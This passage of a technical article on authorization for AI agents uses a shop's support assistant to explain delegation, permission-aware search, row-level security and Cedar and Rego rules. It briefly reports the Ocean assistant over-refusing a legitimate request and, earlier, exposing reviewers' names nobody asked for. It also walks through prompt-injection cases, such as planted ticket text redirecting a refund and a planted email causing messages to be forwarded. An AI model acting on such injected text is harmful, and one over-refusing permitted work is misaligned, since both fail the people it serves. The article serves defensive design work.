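Repeated requests for consent are a practical obstacle. SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) argues that the protocol's permissions are often under-specified and that asking a person to approve each agent interaction creates needless overhead. It proposes that software grant agents limited permissions for specific purposes. SpruceID builds digital identity software and sells technology of this kind, but *Back to the Future* raises a related concern, that people who see too many requests start to click "allow" by reflex. The shop could ask Ada once at the start of her shift and let its software narrow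 the permission for each ticket. For work that continues while she is away from her desk, *AI Identity* describes a method called CIBA, which sends the approval request to her phone.

### When one agent calls another

Suppose the shop adds a payments agent and registers it for refunds of up to 500 euros, because the finance department uses it too. The support assistant, working for Ada, asks it to refund 300 euros to c-318. If the payments agent relies only on its own authority, it will pay a sum that neither Ada nor the assistant could have paid. To prevent this, the shop has to extend the intersection of permissions along the whole chain. The limit is then 100 euros, the smallest of the three limits of 200, 100 and 500 euros. The Coalition for Secure AI states the general requirement that permissions should narrow at each step and must never exceed those of the principal that delegates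 them.

*Overlaying Governance* says that OAuth was not designed to handle such chains efficiently. Token exchange, defined in RFC 8693, can record a chain by nesting one agent's identity inside another's. But the standard requires the receiving service to base its decision only on the token's main fields and the current agent, and includes earlier agents just for information. The authorization server therefore has to apply the support assistant's 100-euro limit when it issues the payments agent's token, because the refund server won't derive the limit from the list of earlier agents.

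A macaroon is a token to which any holder can add restrictions, and cryptography prevents later holders from removing them. The support assistant's software could add "c-318 only, at most 100 euros" and pass the token on without contacting the authorization server. The refund server must still interpret and enforce each restriction. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes CAPMAS, a system that combines macaroons with automatic selection of scopes.

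Permissions are harder to revoke once they have been passed down a chain. If the shop suspends Ada's account in the middle of a task, every permission she passed on should end, as the Coalition for Secure AI recommends. But another clerk, Ben, may be using the same payments agent. The survey describes a system, VERA, that keeps a shared agent's access alive as long as at least one independent chain of permission remains valid. That lets Ben continue, but the shop must also tie each request to its own chain, or Ada's unfinished refund could go through on Ben's permission.

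The Coalition for Secure AI advises organisations to limit the length of the delegation chains they control. Once a chain reaches another company's agent, an organisation can no longer enforce that limit, but it can still restrict what it delegates and how long the permission lasts.

### NIST's concept paper and its follow-up

US guidance on these choices is at an early stage. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, invited comments between 5 February and 2 April. Their questions on authorization included:

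- how to apply zero-trust principles, which treat no request as safe merely because an earlier one passed;
- whether policies can change with an agent's context, for example when new tools let it combine data that the user may not see in combined form;
- how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need;
- how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action and convey its intent;
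- how to handle delegation on behalf of a user, and how to link the agent's identity to the person who approves an action.

The intersection rule resolves much of the delegation problem, and the task limit helps with least privilege. Neither solves the problem of combined data, because each of the two reports on average spending could pass every limit on its own.

The planned project focuses on enterprise use, where an organisation has more control over its agents and the systems they reach. The shop's assistant fits that description. The first phase excludes external agents from untrusted sources, such as a shopping agent that a customer sends to the shop's website. *Back to the Future* notes that businesses may struggle to distinguish such an agent from a person, especially if the customer has shared a password with it.

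The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a conference session on 10 November. The listing still described the demonstration project as planned. The centre has since released a summary of the comments on a new online resource hub and now accepts feedback on a rolling basis. Its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NCCoE), uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the concept paper used "AI", though the paper keeps its original title. The page defines agents in almost the same words as the paper, so the new label doesn't appear to change which systems the project covers.

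*Back to the Future* draws on the public comments and gives some idea of NIST's direction. It recommends separate identities for agents and short-lived, narrow credentials, built on existing standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE. The second post in the series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October.

The concept paper also excludes retrieval-augmented generation, which adds retrieved passages to the model's prompt. The boundary is hard to draw because Booth and colleagues describe agents as systems that get context from other resources while they work. When Ada's assistant searches the returns guide, the search might be outside the project if it runs automatically before the model starts, but inside it if the model calls the search as a tool. Either way, the shop has to choose whose identity the search runs under. If it runs under the shop's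 own account, it can return passages that Ada isn't allowed to read, and the refund server checks her identity too late to keep them out of the prompt.

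## Limiting what the model can read

Once a passage that Ada may not read has entered the prompt, the shop can't reliably keep it out of the answer. The model may paraphrase it, draw a conclusion from it or put one of its figures into an email. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, therefore assume that a model may leak anything in its context, meaning all the text it receives before writing its next output. On that assumption, reading a passage needs permission just as issuing a refund does, and the shop has to check for it before the text reaches the model.

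Text can also do harm by steering the model, as a malicious ticket does. The shop can't refuse to read tickets, so its main defense is to limit what the model does after reading them, partly by using labels that stay attached to the data. Confidential text is simpler to handle because the shop can withhold it from the model.

### The routes into the context

| Route | Example at the shop | What to check |
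|---|---|---|
| Search index | Passages from the returns guide and internal files | Whether Ada may read the source document |
| Database | `get_customer`, `run_report` | Which rows and columns she may see |
| Files | A photo or PDF attached to the ticket | Whether the file belongs to the open ticket |
| Memory | Notes that the assistant saved in earlier sessions | Who may read the records behind the note |
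| Cache | A stored copy of yesterday's sales report | The same rule as for the original |
| Tool results | A reply from the courier's tracking service | Which fields the model needs |

One unchecked route, such as an unrestricted `run_report`, can expose the data that checks on the other routes protect. Training is another route, and run-time checks cannot close it. If the shop fine-tuned its model on old tickets, the model could repeat parts of them without reading anything.

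### Document permissions in search

To make documents searchable, software splits them into chunks of perhaps a few hundred words. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors close together. The software turns a question into a vector in the same way, and the index returns the *k* nearest chunks. The distance between two vectors does not depend on whether Ada may read the text.

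Arceo and Narsing tested a permission check on an index of 300 documents from three invented departments. They had users from one department ask for another's documents. Without the check, 98–100% of these probes returned at least one forbidden chunk, and with it none did. The first figure is unsurprising because the probes asked for forbidden documents. A second test, with 90 prompt injections, is more informative. Without the check, 62–80% of the injections retrieved another department's data, and with it none did. An injection can change what the model searches for, but the model doesn't control the user's identity or the document's owner, which are what the check compares.

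For this to work, the software must copy each document's permissions onto all of its chunks when it builds the index. When Ada sends a query, the software takes her groups from her verified identity and admits only chunks those groups may read. The whole check added about 19 milliseconds in Arceo and Narsing's system, where the model took several seconds.

### Filtering before or after the search

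*Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Vector Databases* (Amanbayev, Tsan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three main ways to apply such a rule. Pre-filtering evaluates the rule before the search and marks which chunks qualify, and the search checks those marks as it runs. Runtime filtering evaluates the rule for a chunk only when the search reaches it. Post-filtering searches everything and then discards whatever the user isn't allowed to read. The paper's experiments covered only pre-filtering and post-filtering.

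Post-filtering is easy to add to an existing system, but it can leave too few results. Suppose the shop's index holds 10,000 chunks, of which clerks may read 1,000. The assistant wants ten passages on broken kettles, and the search fetches the 40 nearest chunks before filtering. If permission has nothing to do with subject, each chunk has a 10% chance of being readable, so on average

40 × 0.1 = 4

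passages survive. Ten or more survive in only about 0.5% of searches, and in about 1.5% none do. Crunchy Data's *Hybrid Search Patterns with Postgres and pgvector* gives the same average for pgvector, an extension that adds vector search to the PostgreSQL database.

To return ten passages on average, the search would have to fetch 10 / 0.1 = 100 chunks, and it would still return fewer than ten almost half the time. Fetching about 155 would give at least ten passages in 95% of searches. The search for the kettle question could also return fewer passages than these figures predict. If the legal department has been in a dispute with the kettle's manufacturer for a year, the department's restricted files may fill all 40 places.

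Measurements show the same drop in results. The blog post *Making HNSW actually work with WHERE clauses* reports searches for ten results among 228,000 films. The search returned all ten with a filter for English, which matched about 60% of the films. It returned one or none with a filter for Japanese (about 3%), and none with a filter for Korean (about 1%). In Arceo and Narsing's test of post-filtering, the search fetched five times as many chunks as it needed. It found all of the right results in a collection of 100 chunks, but only 10% in a collection of 1,000 and 0.2% in a collection of 50,000. No forbidden text leaked, but the search had become useless. The shop might not notice, because a model that receives no passages may tell Ada that the guide has no rule on kettles.

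Newer versions of pgvector can repeat the scan until they find enough permitted results or reach a set limit, according to pgEdge's *Iterative Index Scans*. This makes the results more complete but slows the search. *Filtered Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025), a benchmark of filtered search methods, found that post-filtering tends to lose throughput faster than other methods when few items match. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also considers post-filtering alone insufficient for security, because the store has already released the forbidden chunk and a single faulty filter would pass it to the model.

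Pre-filtering avoids most of this, though it can also miss results. Many indexes are graphs that link each vector to some of its neighbours, and a search follows these links towards the question. When a user may read only a few chunks, the search can fill its list of candidates with forbidden chunks and stop too early. Amanbayev and colleagues found that recall, the share of the true nearest permitted items that a search returns, fell under narrow filters with both pre-filtering and post-filtering. The exception was the database Milvus, which keeps forbidden vectors in a separate queue and uses them only to navigate the graph. *Attribute Filtering in Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025) found that indexes which sort vectors into clusters stayed reliable under narrow filters, while a common graph index with post-filtering often failed to reach 90% recall.

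### Separate indexes

The shop could also build one index for each role, so that a clerk's search covers only chunks the clerk may read. But a chunk that ten roles share would then need ten copies. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, tried this on three collections with 64 to 87 roles each, and storage grew to between 5.3 and 15.1 times the original size.

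Han and colleagues' method, Veda, groups chunks by the exact set of roles that may read them and copies only the groups where a copy saves the most search time. With 10% extra storage, it answered queries 2.2 to 5.6 times as fast as SIEVE, an earlier method that also builds several indexes. The advantage disappears for users who may read nearly everything, so Han and colleagues switched to one shared index with a filter for queries that covered more than 80% of the data.

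They also found that for groups of up to roughly 3,000 vectors, comparing the question with every vector was faster than using a graph index. The shop's clerks may read only 1,000 chunks, so the shop can skip the index for them and scan every chunk without missing any of the closest matches.

| | Recall | Speed | Storage | When a permission changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-filtering | Usually good; graph indexes can miss results under narrow permissions | Little overhead | One copy | Update every affected chunk |
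| Post-filtering | Poor for users who may read little | Fast for broad permissions, slow for narrow ones | One copy | A filter that asks the source applies the change at once |
| Separate indexes | High | Fastest for narrow permissions | Up to 15 copies' worth in Han and colleagues' tests | Move or delete chunks, perhaps rebuild |

The last column matters because an index can hold outdated permissions. If the personnel department closes a salary file at ten in the morning and the index copies permissions at midnight, the assistant can quote the file to Ada for another fourteen hours. Ingber and Liberty (2025), in *Accurate and Efficient Metadata Filtering in Pinecone's Serverless Vector Database*, note that permissions can change independently of the vector index, but the filter must still be accurate when the query runs.

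One remedy is to keep text, vectors and permissions in the same database, so that there is no second copy to become out of date. Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, did this in PostgreSQL with 50,000 documents. Queries limited to one customer's data took 74% less time than in a setup of three separate systems, and no synchronisation gap remained. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that leakage between customers in Budigi and Sirigiri's work fell from 0.2% to zero across 1,000 queries.

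That solves the problem only if the permissions originate in the database. The shop's file server controls who may open the salary file, so the database's copy of the permissions can still be out of date. The shop can pre-filter on that copy and then check the ten remaining chunks against the file server, which takes ten quick lookups. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends a similar pair of filters, with a separate index for the most restricted class. Revocation is hardest for graph indexes that many roles share, because removing one role's vectors can break the links that searches depend on. Han and colleagues leave efficient updates after a revocation as an open problem.

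### The Copilot case

Even up-to-date permissions fail if the software skips the check in some places. Companies that use Microsoft 365 can label an email confidential and set a policy that keeps the Copilot assistant from processing it. In January 2026 a code error made Copilot Chat process such emails anyway in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, as ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails* reports. Microsoft began tracking the fault on 21 January and has since deployed a fix worldwide.

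Microsoft told ITPro that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see, since the affected emails were the user's own. Under the intersection rule, the limit on the agent failed but the limit on the user held. This is less serious than showing one employee another's mail, but the limit on the agent still matters because a summary may not carry the original email's label, and the user can paste it into a message to anyone.

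TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* describes the bug as bypassing the companies' data protection policies, whereas Microsoft said that the policies "remained intact". Both descriptions could be true if the policies stayed in force but the code failed to apply them to two folders. Testing the inbox alone would have missed the failure, so the shop should put a marked document in every location its assistant can search and check each one.

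A working filter can also mislead users if they aren't told that it removed material. Microsoft has told administrators that Copilot users will see a message when a policy has excluded some content. At the shop, Ada would learn from such a message that the answer may be incomplete, but also that restricted material exists.

### Queries that the model writes

`run_report` is harder to limit than a document search because the model writes the SQL. A query can join tables and read any column that the database account can read. Row-level rules restrict which records a query can reach, and column-level rules restrict which fields. In PostgreSQL, the shop could write:

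```sql
ALTER TABLE customers ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY eu_rows ON customers
  FOR SELECT TO assistant_eu
  USING (region = 'EU');

GRANT SELECT (id, region, joined_on, total_spent)
  ON customers TO assistant_eu;
```

When the assistant works for a clerk who serves the EU, it uses the account `assistant_eu`, which has no other rights to the table. The database applies the region rule to every query the model runs on the table. The last statement leaves out names, addresses and dates of birth. A query that uses one of those columns fails with an error, but the database omits hidden rows without an error. If Ada asks for the average spending of all customers, she gets the EU average, and the tool's description should include this limit so that the model can tell her.

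Developers often write the region rule into each tool instead. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) points out that *n* tools over *m* tables give up to *n* × *m* places where the rule can be omitted, or 30 for five tools and six tables. Each omission lets the tool read other regions' records without raising an error. The paper recommends enforcing the rule below the tools. Where a database lacks row-level security, administrators can create views, which are stored queries that behave like tables, and give the assistant's account access only to those views. Setting up either row-level security or views means changing a production database, which usually needs approval.

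AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* demonstrates access limits enforced in the data layer. An insurance company's agent answers questions about claims for policyholders, adjusters and administrators, and one of its tools turns questions into SQL. Before a tool runs, software outside the model exchanges the caller's token for short-lived credentials that match the caller's role. The query runs under those credentials, and the data service applies the role's row and column limits. When the caller is a policyholder, even a query for every claim returns only their own.

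The software consultancy Evil Martians discovered by accident that its AI assistant needed such limits. *Access control for AI agents on Rails* (Platonov and Turner, 2026) describes the assistant, Ocean, which answers employees' questions from the company's internal database. Ocean accepted any single query that only read data. When the company moved its peer reviews into the same database, the chief executive asked whether Ocean could now reveal them. Nobody was sure, so the team used a demonstration copy of the data and asked Ocean for all active reviews, including feedback and scores. Ocean returned them, along with the reviewers' names, which nobody had requested.

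The test involved no attack. The application's own code restricted who could see which review, but Ocean's SQL bypassed those rules by querying the database directly. Read-only access prevented changes to the reviews but did not keep them private.

The company's database, SQLite, has no row-level security, so the team built the limits into the application. For each table, a policy now declares which rows and columns Ocean may show the current user, and a table without a declaration is unavailable. Software checks which tables each SQL query uses and rejects the query if any of them has limits. The model must query those tables through a second tool, which accepts only simple filters and applies the declared limits. When the team repeated the test, Ocean returned two review assignments with their dates but no feedback or scores.

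The fix made some questions slower to answer, because the model now has to fetch permitted records first and then use their identifiers in SQL on the open tables. Ocean also became too cautious, refusing a request for all reviews in the company until the team explained in the prompt that "all" means all rows visible to the user. The explanation made Ocean more useful without changing what it could reach. The design still depends on the software recognising every table in a query. Since its parser follows PostgreSQL's grammar and the database is SQLite, the team allows only SQL that works in both.

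Row-level security can still leak information about hidden rows. For speed, PostgreSQL sometimes applies a query's conditions before the permission rule, so hidden rows can affect how long the query takes even though they stay out of the result. Espiritu and Cash (2026), in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, showed that someone who can send many well-chosen queries can use such traces to reconstruct entire hidden records. In the search engines Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, hidden documents similarly affect the ranking scores of permitted ones. A tool can make these attacks harder by withholding timings and scores and accepting only simple filters. The shop would do better to keep its most sensitive tables, such as payroll, in a database the assistant can't reach.

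### Memory and caches

Before the fix at Evil Martians, Ocean could also use SQL to read its own stored chats and the records of its tool calls, so anything one employee had properly looked up could reach another through the log. Stored chats and tool-call records need the same protection as the data they copy.

The conversation also holds a copy of any customer record the model has read. When Ada closes ticket t-5012 and opens the next one, the rule on `get_customer` blocks new reads of c-318, but the record the model already read is still in its context. Arceo and Narsing call this context accumulation and recommend checking permissions again at every turn. A simpler option for the shop is to start a new conversation for each ticket.

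Long-term memory brings the problem back because it carries information from one conversation to the next. Suppose Ben serves customers in the US, and after his session the assistant saves a note that customer c-771 has threatened to sue. If all clerks share one memory, Ada may see the note when she next asks about legal threats. The shop can treat memory as another search index and give each note the permissions of the records it came from. A reader then needs permission for every record a note draws on. Almost nobody could read a note that summarises many customers, so it's better to keep each note to a single customer.

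Caches can leak restricted data in a less visible way. A supervisor looks up c-318, and the software stores the result for ten minutes under the name `get_customer:c-318`. If Ada's assistant makes the same call during that time, it receives the supervisor's copy, including the fraud score that clerks aren't allowed to see. The software could include the user's permissions in the stored name, so that Ada and the supervisor get separate copies. Or it could store the full record outside the model's reach and apply the field rules at every read, so that a change in Ada's permissions takes effect immediately.

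### Permitted records and forbidden answers

None of these rules solves the problem of aggregation, in which each record or result is permitted but the combination is not. The two reports on average spending in a village are a small example, because together they revealed what the eleventh customer had spent.

Permission to see individual records is separate from permission to see totals. In one version of AWS's insurance example, policyholders may view their own claims but not the summary of all claims. In another, users in the EU may view the summary but no individual claims. A policy can express either rule by forbidding a tool, as long as no other tool gives the same answer. The rule against viewing individual claims would also have to cover the tool that turns questions into SQL.

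A common safeguard for statistics is to refuse any average over fewer than, say, ten people. The village reports meet that minimum because they cover groups of eleven and ten. Raising the minimum doesn't help, since comparing the averages for groups of 1,001 and 1,000 that differ by one person reveals that person's spending just as exactly.

Adding random noise works better. Suppose the software adds a random error with a standard deviation of 50 euros to each total. Subtracting the village totals still gives an estimate of about 150 euros for the eleventh customer, but with a standard deviation of 50 × √2, or about 71 euros. An error of 50 euros would hardly matter on a total of a million. But if the model could request each total 100 times with fresh noise, averaging the results would shrink the error in the difference to about 7 euros.

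Differential privacy turns this idea into a guarantee. A randomised query *M* is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases *D* and *D*′ that differ in one person's data and any set of results *S*,

P[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × P[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

With a small ε, the results are almost equally likely whether or not the database includes a given person, so they reveal little about that person. The ε values of successive queries add up, so the shop would have to set a total budget and stop answering once it was used up. An assistant that makes thousands of calls a day could use up a budget quickly. Giving each clerk a separate budget would no longer help if two clerks compared their answers.

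Most of what the assistant reads is text, and adding noise to text is much harder. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists several attempts to apply differential privacy to words, names, search results or the model's output, and notes that such protections commonly reduce usefulness, speed or search quality. It also describes a system that searches linked records and checks permission at every link. Such a check stops a search from passing through a permitted customer record to a forbidden contract, but it has no effect when every record along the way is permitted.

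Suppose Ada may read the staff rota, the delivery schedule and a list of the shop's leases. The Lyon warehouse's rota, deliveries and lease all end in March. Together, the documents suggest that the warehouse will close, though the directors have told nobody. None of the documents is secret on its own, so every permission check passes. *Protection Is Not One Event* makes the general point that preventing all unauthorised retrieval doesn't show what happens when the user is authorised. Ada could have worked out the closure herself by comparing the three files, but the assistant can combine them when answering an innocent question about March.

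The shop can reduce the risk by limiting which sources a task may combine. A refund for a kettle needs the ticket, the customer's record and the returns guide, so the assistant has no reason to open the rota. An assistant for general questions can't work within such narrow limits, but the shop could forbid it particular combinations, such as the rota with the leases. Somebody then has to think of each combination in advance, and the software has to track what the model has already read.

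## Writing rules for individual tool calls

A rule against combining the staff rota with the leases needs a record of the session, but many of the shop's rules don't. For example, the shop can apply the refund rule to a call by checking Ada's identity, the tool, the arguments and the open ticket.

### The refund rule in Cedar

In Amazon's Cedar language, the rule could look like this:

```cedar
permit (
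  principal is Clerk,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource is Customer
)
when {
  context.agent == "support-assistant" &&
  context.amount_eur > 0 &&
  context.amount_eur <= 100 &&
  context.amount_eur <= principal.refund_limit_eur &&
  resource.region == principal.region &&
  resource == context.ticket_customer
};
```

`permit` means that the rule grants permission; the alternative is `forbid`. The three lines in parentheses are the scope. They select the requests that the rule covers, which are those where a clerk refunds a customer with `issue_refund`. The `when` block adds six conditions, joined by `&&`, which means "and":

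- `context.agent == "support-assistant"` limits the rule to calls that come through the assistant.
- `context.amount_eur > 0` excludes negative refunds, which a careless payment system might treat as charges.
- `context.amount_eur <= 100` is the assistant's own limit.
- `context.amount_eur <= principal.refund_limit_eur` applies the limit in the clerk's staff record, which is 200 euros for Ada.
- `resource.region == principal.region` requires the customer and the clerk to belong to the same region.
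- `resource == context.ticket_customer` requires the customer to be the one on the open ticket.

The model supplies only the amount and the customer number, and the shop's software looks up everything else. Cedar has no floating-point numbers, according to AWS's *Limitations*, so the shop would probably write a refund of 44.95 euros as 4,495 cents.

Suppose the model proposes a refund of 45 euros to c-318. The scope matches. The amount is above zero and below both limits, Ada and the customer are both in the EU, and c-318 is the customer on ticket t-5012. Every condition is true, so Cedar returns Allow.

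Now suppose text planted in the ticket leads the model to try to pay the 45 euros to c-402, another EU customer. The scope and the first five conditions still hold, but c-402 is not the customer on the ticket. No other rule permits the refund, so Cedar returns Deny.

It is easy to make small mistakes when writing such conditions. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes a rule allowing refunds of "$500 or less", but its example code tests for `amount < 500`, so a refund of exactly $500 fails. The shop should therefore test its rule at exactly 100 euros, as well as just above and below.

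### Default deny and forbid rules

Cedar returns Deny if any `forbid` rule matches. Otherwise, it returns Allow if any `permit` rule matches and Deny if none does. A tool that the shop adds next month is therefore unavailable until someone writes a `permit` rule for it, and a reader can find everything the assistant may do by reading the `permit` rules.

The `forbid` rules matter because permissions add up. Suppose the shop also uses Cedar for its ordinary refund screen and writes a second rule that lets clerks refund up to their own limit. If the developer forgets to exclude the assistant, its request to refund 150 euros fails the first rule but satisfies the second, and Cedar allows it. The intersection of Ada's limits and the assistant's has turned into a union. A `forbid` rule restores the lower limit:

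```cedar
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issue_refund",
  resource
)
when {
  context.agent == "support-assistant" &&
  context.amount_eur > 100
};
```

No `permit` rule can override this one, including rules the shop writes later. According to Cedar's documentation, the language was designed this way so that people can understand a `forbid` rule without reading the others. This design also allows an emergency stop. AWS's *Common policy patterns* shows a `forbid` rule with no conditions, which blocks every tool call through a gateway.

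When Cedar can't evaluate a rule, for example because a field is missing, it skips that rule. Skipping a `forbid` rule can let a call through, whereas skipping a `permit` rule can only take permission away. If a bug in the shop's software left out the `agent` field, Cedar would skip the rule above, and the refund screen's rule would allow the 150-euro refund.

Cedar's designers considered having Cedar refuse every request when any rule fails, but rejected this because one faulty rule could then stop an application that had worked with a hundred other rules. Cedar reports the error alongside its answer, so the shop's software can still refuse the refund.

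### The same rule in Rego

Open Policy Agent's language, Rego, can express the same conditions. This version reads the JSON request from the start of this example, with the agent's name added to its context:

```rego
package shop

default allow := false

allow if {
  input.action.name == "issue_refund"
  input.context.agent == "support-assistant"
  input.action.properties.amount_eur > 0
  input.action.properties.amount_eur <= 100
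  input.action.properties.amount_eur <= input.subject.properties.refund_limit_eur
  input.resource.properties.region == input.subject.properties.region
  input.resource.id == input.context.ticket_customer
}
```

Every line in the braces must hold for the rule to allow a call. Otherwise, the `default` line sets the result to refusal, so in Rego the policy's author has to write default deny explicitly. The author also has to decide how prohibitions combine with permissions, for example by adding `not forbidden` to the rule and defining `forbidden` elsewhere.

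In return, Rego can search through lists, match regular expressions and return any JSON value, including "ask". Cedar returns only Allow or Deny, and it matches text only with simple wildcards. These limits make Cedar rules easier for software to analyse, which AWS gives as one of the language's aims. Either language is adequate for the refund rule, so the shop could reasonably choose the one its staff already know.

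### What a ready-made gateway can check

AWS made Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore generally available in March 2026. The service checks tool calls at a gateway, which builds the Cedar request itself. According to AWS's *Policy Overview*, the user in the access token becomes the principal, the tool's name becomes the action, the gateway is the resource, and the tool's arguments go into the context. Other facts in the token, such as the user's role, become tags that a rule can read.

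The service generates a schema from the list of tools and checks each rule against it, which catches rules that name a nonexistent tool. Without this check, a `forbid` rule with a misspelled tool name would block nothing.

The schema also limits which facts a rule can use. The refund rule above needs the customer's region and the open ticket, but the gateway has neither. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, a rule can't use custom attributes or refer to the shop's own types of data. The shop can put the missing facts in the token instead. If it issues a new token for each ticket, with c-318 in a field called `ticket_customer`, the rule can compare that field with the customer number in the call. For rules that depend on earlier calls, AWS offers Dogwood, a language that extends Cedar.

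### Tools that a rule can understand

The refund rule works because `issue_refund` takes a number and a customer. `run_report` takes a SQL query as text, which is much harder to check. The shop could require the text to contain `customer_id = 318`, but a query ending in `customer_id = 318 OR 1 = 1` would also pass and return every customer.

Microsoft's *Designing Least-Privilege Tool Access for AI Agents with Microsoft Foundry*, from October 2026, advises developers to avoid general tools such as `run_sql`, `call_url` and `execute_command` when the job needs only `get_invoice`, `check_order_status` or `create_refund_request`. The shop could replace `run_report` with a tool that takes a customer number and a year and returns that customer's total spending. A Cedar rule could then compare the customer number with the open ticket, as it does for refunds. Managers who need other reports could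 keep `run_report` in a separate assistant that doesn't read tickets.

Microsoft also recommends writing down what an agent may do before connecting each tool. In its example, an agent that reviews invoices may read one approved invoice at a time from one storage container. It may not list, upload, overwrite or delete files, and it may make at most 20 reads per run, each no larger than 5 MB. The record also names the agent's identity and the evidence to log for each decision. Microsoft counts a requirement as not yet enforceable if the developer can't turn it into a role assignment, a tool's input format or a check during the run, so "Use customer data responsibly" would not qualify.

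### When nobody can predict the calls

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege requires knowing what a job needs, and some of what the assistant needs can be looked up. The refund rule stays the same, but the software fills in the customer for each ticket. The security team can therefore review one short rule that still limits the assistant's permission to customer c-318 when it handles that customer's ticket.

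This approach works when the differences between tasks are facts the software already has, but not when they depend on what Ada writes in her request. For example, the shop might let the assistant email only the customer on the ticket. If Ada then asks it to find out from the courier whether the kettle was damaged in transit, the rule blocks a sensible email. If the shop adds couriers to the rule, the assistant can email them during every ticket, including the many that don't involve a courier.

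In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) argue that fixed rules will get this wrong more often as agents take on more kinds of work. For example, deleting an email can be right when the user wants to clear out junk and wrong otherwise. They propose that a language model write a new policy for each task and that ordinary software enforce it. Given Ada's request, the model could add the courier's address for this ticket only.

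An attacker could influence the rules as well as the agent. If the model that writes the policy reads the customer's ticket, text planted there could lead it to permit an email to a stranger, and the enforcement software would then allow that email.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the policy writer

Tsai and Bagdasarian's framework, Conseca, gives the model that writes the policy only information that the developer trusts. In their prototype, this meant the user's request, the user's name, the date, known email addresses and categories, the names of files and folders, and the tools' documentation. The model was not given the text of emails or files. For each tool, the model wrote whether the agent may use it, which arguments are acceptable, and a reason that a person can check.

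One of its policies was for a request to answer urgent work emails. It allowed `send_email` only if the sender was Alice, the recipient had a work address and the subject contained "urgent". It also prohibited deleting anything. When the agent proposed a forbidden command, the software returned the reason it was forbidden so that the agent could try something else.

The prototype's conditions were regular expressions, which are easy to get wrong. The condition in this example checks only that the recipient's address contains `@work.com`, so an address at `work.com.attacker.example` would also pass. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest a simpler language with conditions such as "ends with".

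Choosing what to trust is also difficult. The paper acknowledges that even an email address can be long enough to hold an instruction. At the shop, customers choose their own display names, so including a name in the trusted information could pass customer-written text to the policy writer.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested an agent running on Gemini 1.5 Pro on 20 office tasks. On average, it completed 14.0 tasks without a policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, and none with a fixed policy that blocked all changes. To test security, they planted an email asking for messages about urgent vulnerabilities to be forwarded. Without a policy, the agent forwarded messages even when the user had only asked it to sort email. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one where the user had told the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

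That exception shows the design's main drawback. When the user asks the model to follow instructions in an email, the policy writer can't read the email to see which actions are needed, so it has to permit too much or too little. The test is also too small to give an attack success rate.

### Letting the rules change, but only inwards

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the policy change as the agent learns more. A model writes the first rules from the user's request and the list of tools, before any outside text arrives. After each tool call, a model decides whether the rules might need an update. It is given the call but not the result, so text in the result can't influence that decision. A model reads the result and proposes new rules only if the answer is yes.

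An SMT solver then compares the two sets of rules. This is a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that the old policy allows and *A*(*P*′) the set that the new one allows, the change takes effect automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Any other change counts as an expansion and needs approval. Suppose the assistant may refund up to 100 euros to customer c-318. A proposal to lower the limit to 45 euros passes automatically. A proposal to lower it to 80 euros but allow any customer needs approval, because the solver would find a call that only the new rules allow, such as refunding 80 euros to customer c-402.

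The main test used AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks with instructions planted in the tools' results. With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the share fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as it did without Progent.

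In both tests the software approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% therefore shows how well the model wrote rules, and is little evidence of how well the approval step works. The initial policy alone cut successful attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%, so most of the gain came before any updates. With a careful person reviewing the initial policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed such a review, which seems manageable, though a clerk handling fifty tickets a day may not read each one carefully.

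*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's result may loosen Progent's rules during an update. The comparison step exposes this, but it protects the shop only if someone refuses the change. In Shi and colleagues' tests, attacks aimed at the update step raised the attack success rate only slightly, even with automatic approval.

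### Writing the rules before deployment

*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does most of the rule-writing before the agent starts work. A model drafts rules from the tools' descriptions, records of harmless tasks and examples of successful attacks. An SMT solver then searches for any situation in which the rules would break a stated safety requirement, such as a ban on sending data out on the instructions of untrusted text. If the solver finds one, the model revises the rules. Administrators review the final rules, which then stay fixed.

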